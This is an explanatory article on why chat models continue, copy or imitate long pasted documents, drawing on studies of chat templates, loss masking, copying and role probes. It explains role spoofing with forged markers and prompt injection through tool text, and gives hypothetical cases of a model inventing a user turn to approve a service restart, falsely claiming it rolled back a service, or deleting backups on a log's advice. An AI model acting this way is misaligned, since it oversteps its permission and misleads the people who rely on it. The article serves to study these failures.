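# Why chat models continue, copy or imitate long pasted text instead of answering

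## What does a chat model see when someone pastes in a long document?

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer messages. People often paste a long text into the conversation, such as a contract, source code or a server log, and add a request. Almost all of the context, meaning the text the model reads before it writes, is then pasted material. Usually the model does what the user asked. Sometimes it continues the document, writes a message in the user's name, answers in the voice of someone the document quotes, or loses track of where one message ends and the next begins. The form in which the conversation reaches the model helps explain these failures.

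### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it can pick less probable ones. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, stresses that all language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they were trained for chat.

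Training begins with pretraining on a huge body of text. For each token y in the text, the developer adjusts the model to raise the probability it gave to the token that in fact came next. The quantity to bring down is the loss:

loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over every position t, so it includes every token of every document. This stage produces a base model, which predicts ordinary text and has not been trained as an assistant.

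A base model treats a question as text to continue, and on the web the text after a question is often another question, as in an exam paper or a list of essay topics. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported the standard example, from the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike. If asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might well write similar requests about climate change and then the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike explained that GPT-3 guesses a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

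Post-training, which follows pretraining, turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version. People wrote good replies to customers' prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on them. People then compared pairs of model outputs, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict which output they would prefer. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then made the first model more likely to produce outputs that the second rated highly. The whole procedure took less than 2% of the computing power and data used for pretraining. OpenAI suggested that it "unlocks" abilities already present in the base model more than it adds new ones.

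Since then the line between the two kinds of model has blurred. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. They guessed that Qwen's developers had put question-and-answer text into the pretraining data. The text around a question also mattered. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a short introduction presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant, but the same text cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2% to zero. So base models tend to reply to a question with another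 question, but the strength of that tendency depends on the pretraining data and the format of the prompt.

### From a conversation to one stream

A chat model receives the separate messages in a chat window as one sequence of tokens. A fixed format called a chat template turns the messages into that sequence. In a common design, the template writes each message as a start marker, a word for the role (system, user, assistant or tool), the text, and an end marker. The system role is for the developer's standing instructions, and the tool role is for whatever a program or a web search returned. Formats differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same Mistral base model, one of which wraps the user's words in a pair of instruction markers while the other puts a role label before every turn.

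People who use a model through an app never see this format. OpenAI (2025) trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on its own format, called harmony, and tells users of hosted versions that the serving software will handle the formatting.

The markers are special tokens, which only the template can insert. If a user types the characters that spell the start marker, "im_start" between vertical bars and angle brackets, the typed string looks the same on a screen as the real marker. But the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens and gives each its number, breaks the typed string into several ordinary tokens, while the template inserts one token with a number reserved for it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that without this arrangement, anyone who could get text into the context could forge a message from the user.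 They add that a model could identify a speaker without error by looking back to the most recent special token and reading the role word directly after it.

Serving software has to maintain this separation, though. A usage example in Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a standard training tool, passes a whole conversation to the model as one typed string, including the markers. If software built such a string around a user's text without checking it, a forged marker could pass as a real one. The model also has to learn what the markers mean. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on an open model, the model's developers taught it the roles and the control tokens during supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training on example conversations. The architecture doesn't force a model to use the look-back rule, and both Edelman and colleagues and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026),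 in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found models that identified the speaker by style or by imitation markers instead.

The template also governs where the model's turn starts and stops. Before the model writes, the software adds a start marker and the word "assistant" to the end of the stream. Hugging Face warns that without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The software stops generation when the model produces a stop token or reaches a length limit. The end-of-message marker often serves as the stop token, and *SFT Trainer* tells developers to make the two match so that replies end correctly. If the model fails to produce the stop token, it keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, because the software has no other way to detect a finished answer.

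### A log of 60,000 tokens and a question of 15

In an invented example, a shop's website fails overnight and an employee pastes the 60,000-token server log into a chat model. The log stops at 03:14:07. It contains error lines from several services, some notes the on-call engineer typed in lower case, and plain-text conversations between the shop's support chatbot and customers, with the chatbot's turn markers spelled out. Below the log, the employee types "Which service failed first, and what should we restart to bring checkout back?" The question is 15 tokens long, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token.

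With no system message, the stream looks like this in outline:

| Part of the stream, in order | Tokens | Where it comes from |
|---|---:|---|
| Start marker, the word "user", line break | 3 | chat template |
| Server log | 60,000 | pasted material |
| Question | 15 | the employee |
| End marker, line break | 2 | chat template |
| Start marker, the word "assistant", line break | 3 | chat template |
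| Total | 60,023 | |

The only dialogue in this stream is the question, which takes up 15 of the 60,023 tokens, or 0.025%. Adding the eight template tokens brings the conversational part to 0.04%. After the model writes a 200-token answer, the question and answer together make up only 0.36% of the stream. Even with a 1,000-token system message at the front, the log would make up more than 98%.

A small share of the tokens can still have a large influence. The model can give 15 tokens great weight when it computes the next one, and the assistant label comes directly before the answer. But very little of the text has the form of a conversation, and much of it has a strong form of its own, with a timestamp at the start of every line.

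In the outline, no special token separates the log from the question, which matters as much as the share. Both are under the same user label, so a model that follows the look-back rule perfectly will attribute all 60,015 tokens to the user. That is correct, but only the content shows that the user wrote the last line and merely supplied the rest. If a tool had fetched the log, the template would have put it in a separate message with a tool label. The question would then normally come before the log, with 60,000 tokens between it and the start of the answer.

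### What chat training scores

Pretraining scores a model on every token. Chat training usually does not. Developers apply a loss mask, which gives each position a weight m of 1 or 0:

loss = − Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / Σ mₜ

In the standard arrangement, m is 1 on the assistant's text and 0 elsewhere. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes how this works for a set of Qwen3 models. The software measures the length of everything before the assistant's turn and replaces the targets in that stretch with a code that the loss calculation ignores. The model therefore learns to predict the assistant's reasoning and answer, but not the system prompt or the user's message. It still reads the masked text and uses it to make its predictions.

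Suppose a developer used the log conversation as a training example, with a good answer of 200 tokens. After masking, only the answer and its end marker would count towards the loss, which is 201 tokens out of 60,224, or a third of one percent. If the same log were in the pretraining data, nearly all of its 60,000 tokens would count. Any skill the base model has at writing log lines came from direct training on such text. Standard chat training neither rewards nor penalises log lines in the user's message. It penalises writing them only indirectly, by raising the probability of other text in the assistant's turn.

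Developers differ on which parts of a conversation they score. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that when a conversation has several assistant turns, the developer may score all of them, or only the last if the earlier ones serve just as context. In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the version of the model that answers directly learned from every assistant turn, while the version that reasons first learned only from the final turn of each training sample. For agents, which are models that act through tools, *What Broke & Why* (2026) scores the model's reasoning, tool calls and answers and masks whatever the tools return. It warns that training on tool output teaches a model to hallucinate that output. A fault in the mask could therefore directly train a model to continue documents.

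Masking is also optional. In *SFT Trainer*, developers have to switch it on for conversations. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) calls a zero weight on the prompt conventional but argues for changing it, because a model that gets no learning signal from prompts may struggle to understand new ones. Researchers who want a simulated user reverse the mask. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) scored the user's turns and the token that closes each turn, so that the model would learn to finish a message as well as write one.

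An ordinary chat model will also write the user's turn if its input ends where one begins. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open-weight chat models answer a question, then opened a new turn under the user label and had the same model continue. At temperature 0, most of them hardly ever produced a message that reacted to the answer. They often repeated the original question or carried on as the assistant. At temperature 1.0, one model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from no genuine follow-ups to 22% on a set of school mathematics problems. Masking out user text during training would explain the poor quality of these turns, although masked training can still affect them. When Shekkizhar and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to collaborate better, scoring only the assistant's side, its user turns also improved. Nothing in the model itself blocks it from writing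 as the user, but in normal use the stop token and the surrounding software prevent the situation in which it would.

### Four failures on the same log

A good reply to the employee would name the service that failed first, point to the line that shows it and say what to restart.

In document continuation, the model writes what would come next in the pasted material instead of replying to the request about it. Here the output might start at 03:14:08, one second after the log breaks off, and continue with made-up timeouts and retries in the correct format. This is worse than an obviously broken reply because an employee who skimmed the output could mistake it for a quotation from the log.

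An invented user turn is a message that appears in the conversation as the user's but that the user never sent. The model might identify the payments service correctly, then keep writing past the end of its answer and add a line in which the employee tells it to go ahead with the restart. If it acts on that line, it restarts the service without the employee's permission. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) mentions a Qwen model that frequently opened a new user turn after finishing its reasoning. An invented user turn can also be caused by the harness, the software that builds a model's context, runs its tools and displays its messages.

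The model can also answer the question while adopting the voice of someone quoted in the document. Suppose it replies, "payments went first, i rolled it back at 2:50, should be ok now". This answers the request rather than continuing the log, but the lower case and the "i" belong to the engineer on call. Copying the engineer's spelling is harmless, but the model's claim to have rolled back a service is false and could persuade the employee to do nothing.

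A misread message boundary is an error about where a message starts or stops. The log contains the support chatbot's old conversations with their markers spelled out, and the model may treat one of these as an earlier part of its own conversation. It might then tell the employee that, as it said before, the refund will take five days. This is also role confusion, which means treating text as coming from a role other than the one on its label, because the model has treated the chatbot's words as assistant text when they are under the user label. Conversely, the model may take the employee's question for the last line of the log, missing the end of the pasted material, which the template never marked.

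Document continuation, an invented user turn and a borrowed voice are visible in the conversation. A misread boundary is a fault in how the model interprets its input, so an observer has to infer it from the output or from measurements inside the model. The categories therefore overlap. For example, a model that mistakes the question for a log line may well write the next log line, and an observer who sees only the output will record document continuation.

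### The opposite error

A model can also answer or obey text that it was only meant to process. If stored conversations include a customer's request to cancel an order, a model with access to the shop's systems can cancel it. If a log contains a script's advice to delete old backups, the model can delete them. In these cases the model still acts as an assistant but responds to the wrong request, whereas in document continuation it behaves as though it were producing the document.

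Ye and colleagues describe the tool label as a sign that text comes from outside and that the model should use it but never obey it. Planting commands in such text so that a model will carry them out is called prompt injection, and most research on confused roles concerns that attack. A model can also follow an instruction from the wrong source when there is no attacker, as the customer's request shows. It doesn't always do so because it has mistaken who is speaking. Ye and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it misjudged the source or judged it correctly and complied anyway. When the log is pasted into the user's own message, the labels are even less useful, because the customer's request and the employee's question have the same label.

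### Continuation on request

Whether an output is a failure depends on what the model was asked or trained to do. A user who pastes in half a story and asks for the rest wants document continuation, and so does a programmer who asks for the end of a function. A model that plays a character on instruction has not slipped into a quoted voice. A model that researchers have trained to simulate users is not inventing a user turn, in the sense meant here, when it writes one. A model can also quote ten lines of a pasted log as evidence while answering a question.

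Developers also use continuation deliberately. In a technique Hugging Face calls prefilling, the software writes the first words of the assistant's reply, such as the opening of a structured data record, and removes the end marker so that the model completes the message.

The harder cases are those where the software causes the output by accident. If a program omits the label that marks the start of the assistant's turn, the model may extend an employee's question instead of answering it. The employee sees a failure, but the model has continued a message that was left open, and its training may be fine. Anyone who counts these failures without checking the exact text the model received will attribute them to the model.

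## When do models copy or continue pasted text instead of doing the task?

Document continuation is easy to confuse with copying and with doing the task badly. If a model prints lines from the server log that the employee pasted, it is copying. If it answers in its own words but names the wrong service, it has understood the request but done the task badly. Most tests of long inputs only mark answers right or wrong, so all three failures get the same score. Researchers have measured copying closely and have measured poor performance many times, but they have recorded continuation mostly in passing.

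### Editing one sentence with the whole document attached

The clearest observation comes from *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a study of post-editing, the correction of draft machine translations, from English into Korean. A model received one English sentence and its draft translation. In one version of the task, it also received the whole document in both languages as background. The instructions were to return only the corrected sentence and never to copy from the documents.

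In preliminary experiments, Kim and Kim put the documents at the start of the prompt. This often led the models to overlook the translation task and sometimes to copy the entire document word for word. Kim and Kim give no rates. It is less clear what the models wrote when they overlooked the task without copying the document, and some of those outputs may have been continuations. For the main experiments, Kim and Kim moved the documents to the end of the prompt and included a worked example.

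The new order did not remove the problem. Kim and Kim examined outputs from LLaMA3-8B, a small model without official support for Korean, that had more edits than there were words in the text used for comparison. Such outputs were much more common when the document was in the context. Almost all the extreme cases they inspected by hand contained fluent but irrelevant phrases. In one example, the sentence to edit was the headline "A final push for female equality". The model returned a headline when it didn't have the document, but when it did, it wrote two sentences saying that the World Bank wanted to reach gender parity sooner and was about to announce a strategy.

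Kim and Kim traced the extra phrases to other parts of the document, so this is copying, at least in substance. It looks like continuation because an article's opening sentences normally follow its headline, and someone who saw only the headline and the output could not tell the difference. Automatic scoring didn't reveal the problem either, because a standard measure of translation quality still gave such outputs a fairly high score of about 0.78.

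Judging by output length, the problem seems to have been widespread in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger models. Its average output rose from 67 tokens without the document to 192 with it, and Kim and Kim classed 65.3% of its outputs as length outliers, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Length alone doesn't show whether the extra tokens were copied text, new text or commentary.

Given the same prompts, GPT-4o-mini produced edits that three professional translators ranked at least as high as those of human post-editors. It changed the draft less as documents got longer and often returned it unchanged. This is also copying, but of the draft rather than the document, and it is harmless when the draft is good.

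### Copying in reasoning traces

Many recent models write a reasoning trace, or working notes, before they answer. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that trace repeats the prompt. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B and two smaller Qwen3.5 models on GSM-Infinite, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. Each problem takes 10 to 20 operations, and the facts needed to solve it are scattered among many other numerical statements. A program generates the problems, so the researchers knew which sentences mattered. They built versions that were 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

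Their measure slides a window of n tokens along the trace and checks whether each window occurs anywhere in the prompt:

Overlapₙ = (1 / (m − n + 1)) × Σ 1[yᵢ … yᵢ₊ₙ₋₁ occurs in x]

Here x is the prompt, y is the trace and m is the length of the trace in tokens. The sum counts the windows that have a match. Suppose a prompt contains "the payments service timed out at two" and the trace reads "so the payments service timed out first". If each word is one token, the trace has five windows of three tokens. Three of them occur in the prompt, so the overlap is 60%.

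At 8,000 tokens, the three-token overlap ranged from 20.0% for Claude to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest Qwen model. The overlap rose with length in all seven models. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude, which copied least.

Some of that rise would happen even without copying, because a longer prompt contains more three-token sequences that a trace could match by chance. Fang and colleagues identified deliberate transcription using ten-token windows, which are much harder to match by chance. At 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-token windows in Qwen3.5-9B's traces came straight from the prompt.

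Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. In DeepSeek-V3.2's traces at 64,000 tokens, accuracy was between 55% and 64% when the ten-token overlap was below 0.4. Above that, accuracy fell to 11% and then to zero, while the traces grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Harder problems could have caused both the copying and the errors, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers grouped problems by the number of steps they required.

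What the model copied also mattered. Fang and colleagues divided the overlap with the relevant sentences by the overlap with everything else:

r = Overlap₁₀(trace, relevant text) / Overlap₁₀(trace, irrelevant text)

In six of the seven models, including DeepSeek, correct answers had higher values of r than wrong ones. Claude was the exception, but the ratio was not very informative for it because it copied so little: 94% of its traces had an overlap below 0.2. Claude was still less accurate in the traces where it copied more, but those traces were not longer.

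Copying a few relevant sentences is a sensible way to start on a long problem, but copying indiscriminately seems to cause harm. The evidence is mostly correlational, although models became more accurate when Fang and colleagues trained them to copy only relevant text.

In one trace, a Qwen3.5 model was asked to find the three most frequent words in a long sequence of nonsense words. It correctly identified the task and proposed to list the words and count them. It then copied the input until it had used all 16,384 tokens it was allowed, and never answered. The overlap was 97.6%. The model copied because it had chosen a reasonable method that it could not stop, not because it treated the sequence as its own writing. All of these measurements concern reasoning traces, which users often do not see in full. They do not measure how often the same models fill their final replies with pasted text.

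### How attention copies

Attention is the part of a language model that lets it draw on earlier tokens. To compute the next token, the model gives each earlier token a weight and takes more information from those with higher weights. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a model could use attention to copy a text.

A model can copy text by matching local context. It finds an earlier place where the last few tokens it wrote also occur, and writes whatever came next there. If it has just written "payments timed out", it finds those words in a pasted log and adds the word that followed them. The attention components that do this are called induction heads. The model can also copy by position. For example, it determines that the next token is the 40th of the copy and fetches the 40th token of the original.

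Copying by position would always be correct, but it is awkward for a language model. If the original is n tokens long and b tokens separate it from the copy, each copied token is n + b tokens after its source. That distance varies between inputs, whereas the usual methods of encoding position make fixed distances easiest to use. Wen and colleagues proved that a one-layer model with such an encoding cannot copy every string of zeros and ones up to five symbols long. Two layers are enough in principle, so large models could learn the method, but Wen and colleagues conclude that training biases them against it.

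Context matching is easier but unreliable on repetitive text. If the same three tokens occur in 200 places, a model can't use them to find the right place to copy from. Wen and colleagues built 1,000-token strings by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens and then randomly flipping some tokens. All three models they tested this way copied less accurately when more of the exact repetitions remained. In the main tests, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all failed on a substantial share of strings well within their context limits, and their accuracy often fell far below 50% on longer strings.

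Wen and colleagues conjecture that large models mix the two methods. Their direct evidence comes from small models they trained to copy. In one of these, some attention went to the fixed markers around the original, which would help the model work out a position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. Nobody has shown the same mixture inside the large models, but their accuracy falls with both length and repetition, which fits the conjecture.

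These models were trying to follow an instruction to copy. Unwanted copying is a different failure, but context matching could contribute to both. Once a model has written the first few tokens of a pasted sentence, for whatever reason, those tokens match the original and make the sentence's next token more likely. Each copied token extends the match. A model matching context this way might copy long passages it doesn't need and still lose its place in a passage it was instructed to reproduce.

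The same mechanism could also help models continue a text as well as copy it, though no experiment has tested this. At the end of a server log, the model has no next line to copy, but the last few tokens resemble the ends of hundreds of earlier lines, each followed by a line break, a timestamp and a service name. Context matching would supply the format of the next line, and the model's general ability to predict text would fill in the details.

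### Is length to blame?

Copying in reasoning traces increases with input length, as do many other errors. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems and inserted essays between the evidence, which came first, and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question exactly, to check that it could still find them.

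With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, about as many as when the problems were short, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. On an even simpler task, adding up three variables from a list of 50, its score fell from 96% to 37% as the input grew to 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

Essays might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and performance still fell. They then masked the filler, which means that they blocked the model from attending to it at all. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

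| Masked tokens | Adding variables | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 97.0 | 86.1 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| 3,750 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 51.5 | 51.8 |
| 7,500 | 62.0 | 82.8 | 46.9 | 35.3 |
| 15,000 | 73.0 | 81.8 | 47.3 | 40.8 |
| 30,000 | 47.0 | 66.5 | 41.7 | 7.3 |

With the filler masked, the model had no long text to copy or continue, so these losses in accuracy must come from doing the task badly. A drop in accuracy on long inputs is therefore weak evidence that a model is copying or continuing a document, even when the input contains one.

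In one example with 25,000 spaces, the model kept behaving as an assistant but made an ordinary error. The task was to find x3, given that x1 was 100, x2 equaled x1, and x3 was x2 plus 46. The model correctly restated that x2 was 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that it could not answer.

Larger commercial models of the time were much steadier. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the variables perfectly. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. Du and colleagues also found that deliberate copying could recover some of the lost accuracy. When they had Mistral-7B recite the evidence and then solve the problem from that short recitation alone, its accuracy on the mathematics problems at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

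Older benchmarks show the same general decline. *LIFBENCH* (2024) gave 20 models long lists, collections of documents or single long documents, followed by an instruction, at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Most models got significantly worse beyond 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. Their ability to pick out key elements of the input fell most, but their ability to produce the required format held up. If models had continued the documents more often as length increased, they would also have missed the format more often. This suggests that outright continuation was not the main cause of the decline, although the benchmark did not look for it.

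*LIFBENCH* also tested base models, which usually scored below the versions trained to follow instructions (instruction-tuned). Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.422 out of 1 as a base model and 0.694 after instruction tuning. The order reversed on one task, labeling a batch of documents. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.726 on it and the instruction-tuned version 0.609, so instruction tuning does not improve every kind of work on long text.

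Longer inputs can help when the added text is useful. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) filled prompts with worked examples. On a group of tasks that were mostly classification, GLM-4-9B's score rose from 31.6 with 1,000 tokens of examples to 72.9 with 128,000. But on tasks where the model could not just look up a similar example, Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 54.4 at 64,000 tokens to 18.6 at 128,000. At the greater length, it often got stuck repeating the same reasoning and ignored an instruction to summarise in one sentence. Qwen2-72B scored about 48 at both lengths. Zou and colleagues suspect that Llama's later training included too little very long text.

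Not every kind of copying increases with length. *Ada-LEval* (2024) counted how often a model gave the answer from a worked example in the prompt instead of solving the new problem. On one task, GPT-4 Turbo did so in 12.5% of cases at 1,000 tokens and 2.0% at 16,000. Not every match was an error, because the example's answer was sometimes correct by chance. The worked example stayed fixed as the prompt grew, whereas in the experiments by Fang and colleagues, the text that the models copied grew.

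### Position and the kind of text

Kim and Kim's preliminary tests suggest that putting a document at the start of the prompt is risky. But Du and colleagues also put most of the text before the question, as did *LIFBENCH*, and the models they tested generally attempted the task. The type of task may explain the difference. Kim and Kim wanted one Korean sentence as output, and the context was full of Korean sentences, including a draft of the right one, so a sentence from the document would look much like a correct answer. A model that must return a number or a labelled list has less opportunity to slip into copying or continuing the text.

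Longer inputs still lowered scores when Du and colleagues placed the evidence directly before the question, with the blank space in front of both. Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. For *Context Rot*, a report from the database company Chroma, Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on long texts with a single fact hidden at one of 11 positions. They found that position had no notable effect on whether a model could find the fact.

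The text around the fact did affect the results. Hong and colleagues used either complete essays and papers or the same sentences in random order. All 18 models did better with the shuffled sentences, although the researchers had expected the fact to stand out more in orderly text. They offer no firm explanation. Possibly, coherent text gives a model stronger predictions about what comes next, and these compete with the question. If so, a model would also be more likely to continue a well-written document than a jumble of the same length. The experiment didn't test this, because it measured only whether models found the fact.

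Comparisons between real kinds of text are hard to interpret because the texts also differ in length and purpose. In Kim and Kim's study, adding the document led Qwen2.5-32B to make its largest changes in literary texts, while the GPT models and LLaMA3-8B changed news articles most. The literary documents were also by far the longest, with a median of 608 segments against 153 for news. Fang and colleagues measured a three-token overlap of 36.9% for one Qwen3.5 model on a synthetic search benchmark and 24.9% on a benchmark of varied long documents, both at 32,000 tokens, but the two benchmarks also set different tasks.

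A pasted transcript adds a complication because it looks like the model's own conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared paired tasks in which a model received information either through an earlier dialogue or in a fresh prompt. Each model attempted 48 tasks. In 34 cases the model succeeded only with the fresh prompt, and in 5 cases only with the dialogue. The form of the context could explain this gap, but a dialogue can also contain more text and earlier mistakes that the model then builds on. The dialogue in this study was also the model's real history rather than a pasted transcript.

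### Running past the end

Hong and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring continuation. They told models to reproduce a sequence of words exactly. Each sequence was 25 to 10,000 words long and repeated a single word, as in "apple apple apple", with one different word somewhere in it. The models could write up to twice as many tokens as the input contained, subject to their own output limits, so the researchers could see whether the models stopped in the right place.

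As the sequences they had to copy got longer, models often kept repeating the common word until they hit the output limit. GPT-4 Turbo wrote too much on sequences of 50 to 250 words, came close to the right number at 500, and wrote too little beyond that. So models do sometimes continue past the end of a text that they should only copy. But a row of identical words gives a model that has lost count little to show where to stop, unlike a contract or a log, which has a recognisable last line.

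Some outputs contained text that was not in the prompt. Given 10,000 words, mostly "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro began to produce what looks like the web address of a news story about sheriff's deputies in Orange County, California. Given 5,000 repetitions of "golden", Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed to take a break and perhaps go to the beach, then repeated this in a loop. These outputs resemble fragments of web pages or casual messages, which a model would have seen in pretraining. Hong and colleagues treated random outputs like these as failures to attempt the task and left them out of the accuracy scores. Such failures made up 4.21% of cases for Qwen3-8B.

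No published study seems to have measured how often chat models from 2025 or 2026 continue a pasted document, or to have compared prose, code and transcripts of equal length. Liu and colleagues did count outputs that continued the text instead of answering, but they tested base models on short mathematics questions. Studies of long contexts have mainly measured whether the answer was right. They count an output as an error whether it continues a log with an invented line or answers a question about the log incorrectly, and the two can only be told apart by reading the outputs.

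### Answering what should be transcribed

The opposite error, answering text that the model was only meant to process, also occurs in transcription. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash Transcriptions*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posting as Quinn_Damerell described using the model to transcribe speech. The developer estimated that it worked 95% of the time and tried to answer the speaker the other 5%. If someone said "What model are you?", the model usually replied that it was Google Gemini instead of transcribing the question.

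The developer had written a long system prompt to prevent this, instructing the model to return only the words spoken, never to chat or answer, and to ignore any instructions in the audio. The prompt even included "What model are you?" as an example, with the correct transcript.

Post-training is a plausible explanation because it rewards a model for answering questions in the user's turn, and here that turn contained only a spoken question. If so, the same training that should keep a model from continuing a log would also make it worse at transcription. However, the evidence is one person's report, and the rate it gives is an estimate. A forum respondent tried to reproduce the fault and found that transcription worked correctly.

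## How does a model work out who is speaking?

A model's behaviour alone cannot show whether it has mistaken the source of a text. Several studies from 2026 therefore measure which role the model assigns to the text, either by examining the model's internals or by asking it.

### A correct method and its rivals

The correct method is the look-back rule, which is to read the role word after the most recent special token. Edelman and colleagues found that two attention layers are enough to do this. The first layer records which role words come directly after a start marker. The second layer finds the latest "user" or "tool" recorded this way and reads which word it is. Edelman and colleagues proved that this network identifies the sender correctly in every conversation up to a fixed length, even if a message imitates another role's style or contains imitation markers.

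A model does not have to learn this method, because others give the same answers on ordinary conversations. Users tend to write short requests and tools tend to return structured data, so a model could judge by content. In Edelman and colleagues' construction, each token x has a score:

ℓ(x) = log (P_user(x) / P_tool(x))

The score is positive if the token is more common in user messages and negative if it is more common in tool output. With different weights, the same network can use the average score of the nearby text, C, instead of the role word, or it can combine the two. In simplified form:

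z = (1 − w) × C + w × r

Here r is +1 if the role word is "user" and −1 if it is "tool", and w is the weight on the role word. The network attributes the message to the user if z is positive and to a tool if z is negative.

Suppose a tool returns a typical block of data with C = −0.8. Both terms of z are negative, so any w between 0 and 1 gives the right answer. If the tool instead returns a customer's email that reads like a request, with C = +0.8, then z = 0.8 − 1.8w, and the network wrongly attributes the email to the user whenever w is below about 0.44. If the training data contains only typical tool output, the network already classifies every message correctly, so training does little to raise w.

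Markers raise the same problem, because a network that accepts any string resembling a start marker behaves exactly like one that accepts only the real token, as long as no message contains such a string. Edelman and colleagues use the construction to illustrate what a network could do. They do not claim that trained models contain it.

Fine-tuning experiments show that models do learn such shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to distinguish system text from user text, but the models often relied on the type of task or on how close the text was to the start of the context. Adding training examples that broke these shortcuts only partly helped, and Wang and colleagues compare the process to applying one patch after another.

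### How a role probe works

A role probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each token, and estimates which role the model assigns to that token. Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a probe because the text labelled as user also sounds like a user. The probe could learn to recognise questions and requests without detecting the label at all.

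Ye and colleagues avoided this by using the same text for every role. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from large pretraining datasets and made five copies of each, which they labelled as system text, user text, reasoning, assistant answers and tool output respectively. They treat reasoning as a separate role, although many templates place it inside the assistant's turn. Because a final answer normally follows some reasoning, it starts later in the context, so they padded the other copies with random text to stop the probe from telling the roles apart by position.

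They then ran every copy through the model and recorded the activations at each token of the passage, leaving out the tokens of the label itself. On these activations they trained a separate classifier for each layer of the model:

P(role r | h) = exp(aᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₛ exp(aₛ · h + bₛ)

Here h is the list of activations at one token, and training sets the weights aᵣ and bᵣ for each role. The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. Since every passage appears under every label, the classifier can only learn how the label changes the activations. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not seen in training.

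A probe's probabilities add up to 100% across the roles, so they cannot show that a token has no role. The method also works only if a linear classifier can tell the roles apart. Ye and colleagues write in their online account of the work that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer separated reasoning as well. Most of the detailed results come from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which separates all the roles well.

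### A conversation about tomatoes

Ye and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b take part in a short conversation in which a user asks how to grow tomatoes and then where a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them. The model reasons and answers each time. The researchers then ran the conversation through the model again in three versions: with the correct labels, with no labels, and with everything inside a single user message. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to each text's original role.

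| Original role of the text | Correct labels | No labels | All labelled as user |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant answer | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the labels barely changed the pattern in the activations, so the activations don't depend only on labels. Even inside the user message, the model's old reasoning had a user score of only 2%, and its old answers had a score of 1%. Ye and colleagues conclude that a reasoning label and a reasoning style produce the same internal signal, and that style produces it more strongly. They compare the model to someone who judges a stranger's profession by speech and dress instead of checking an ID.

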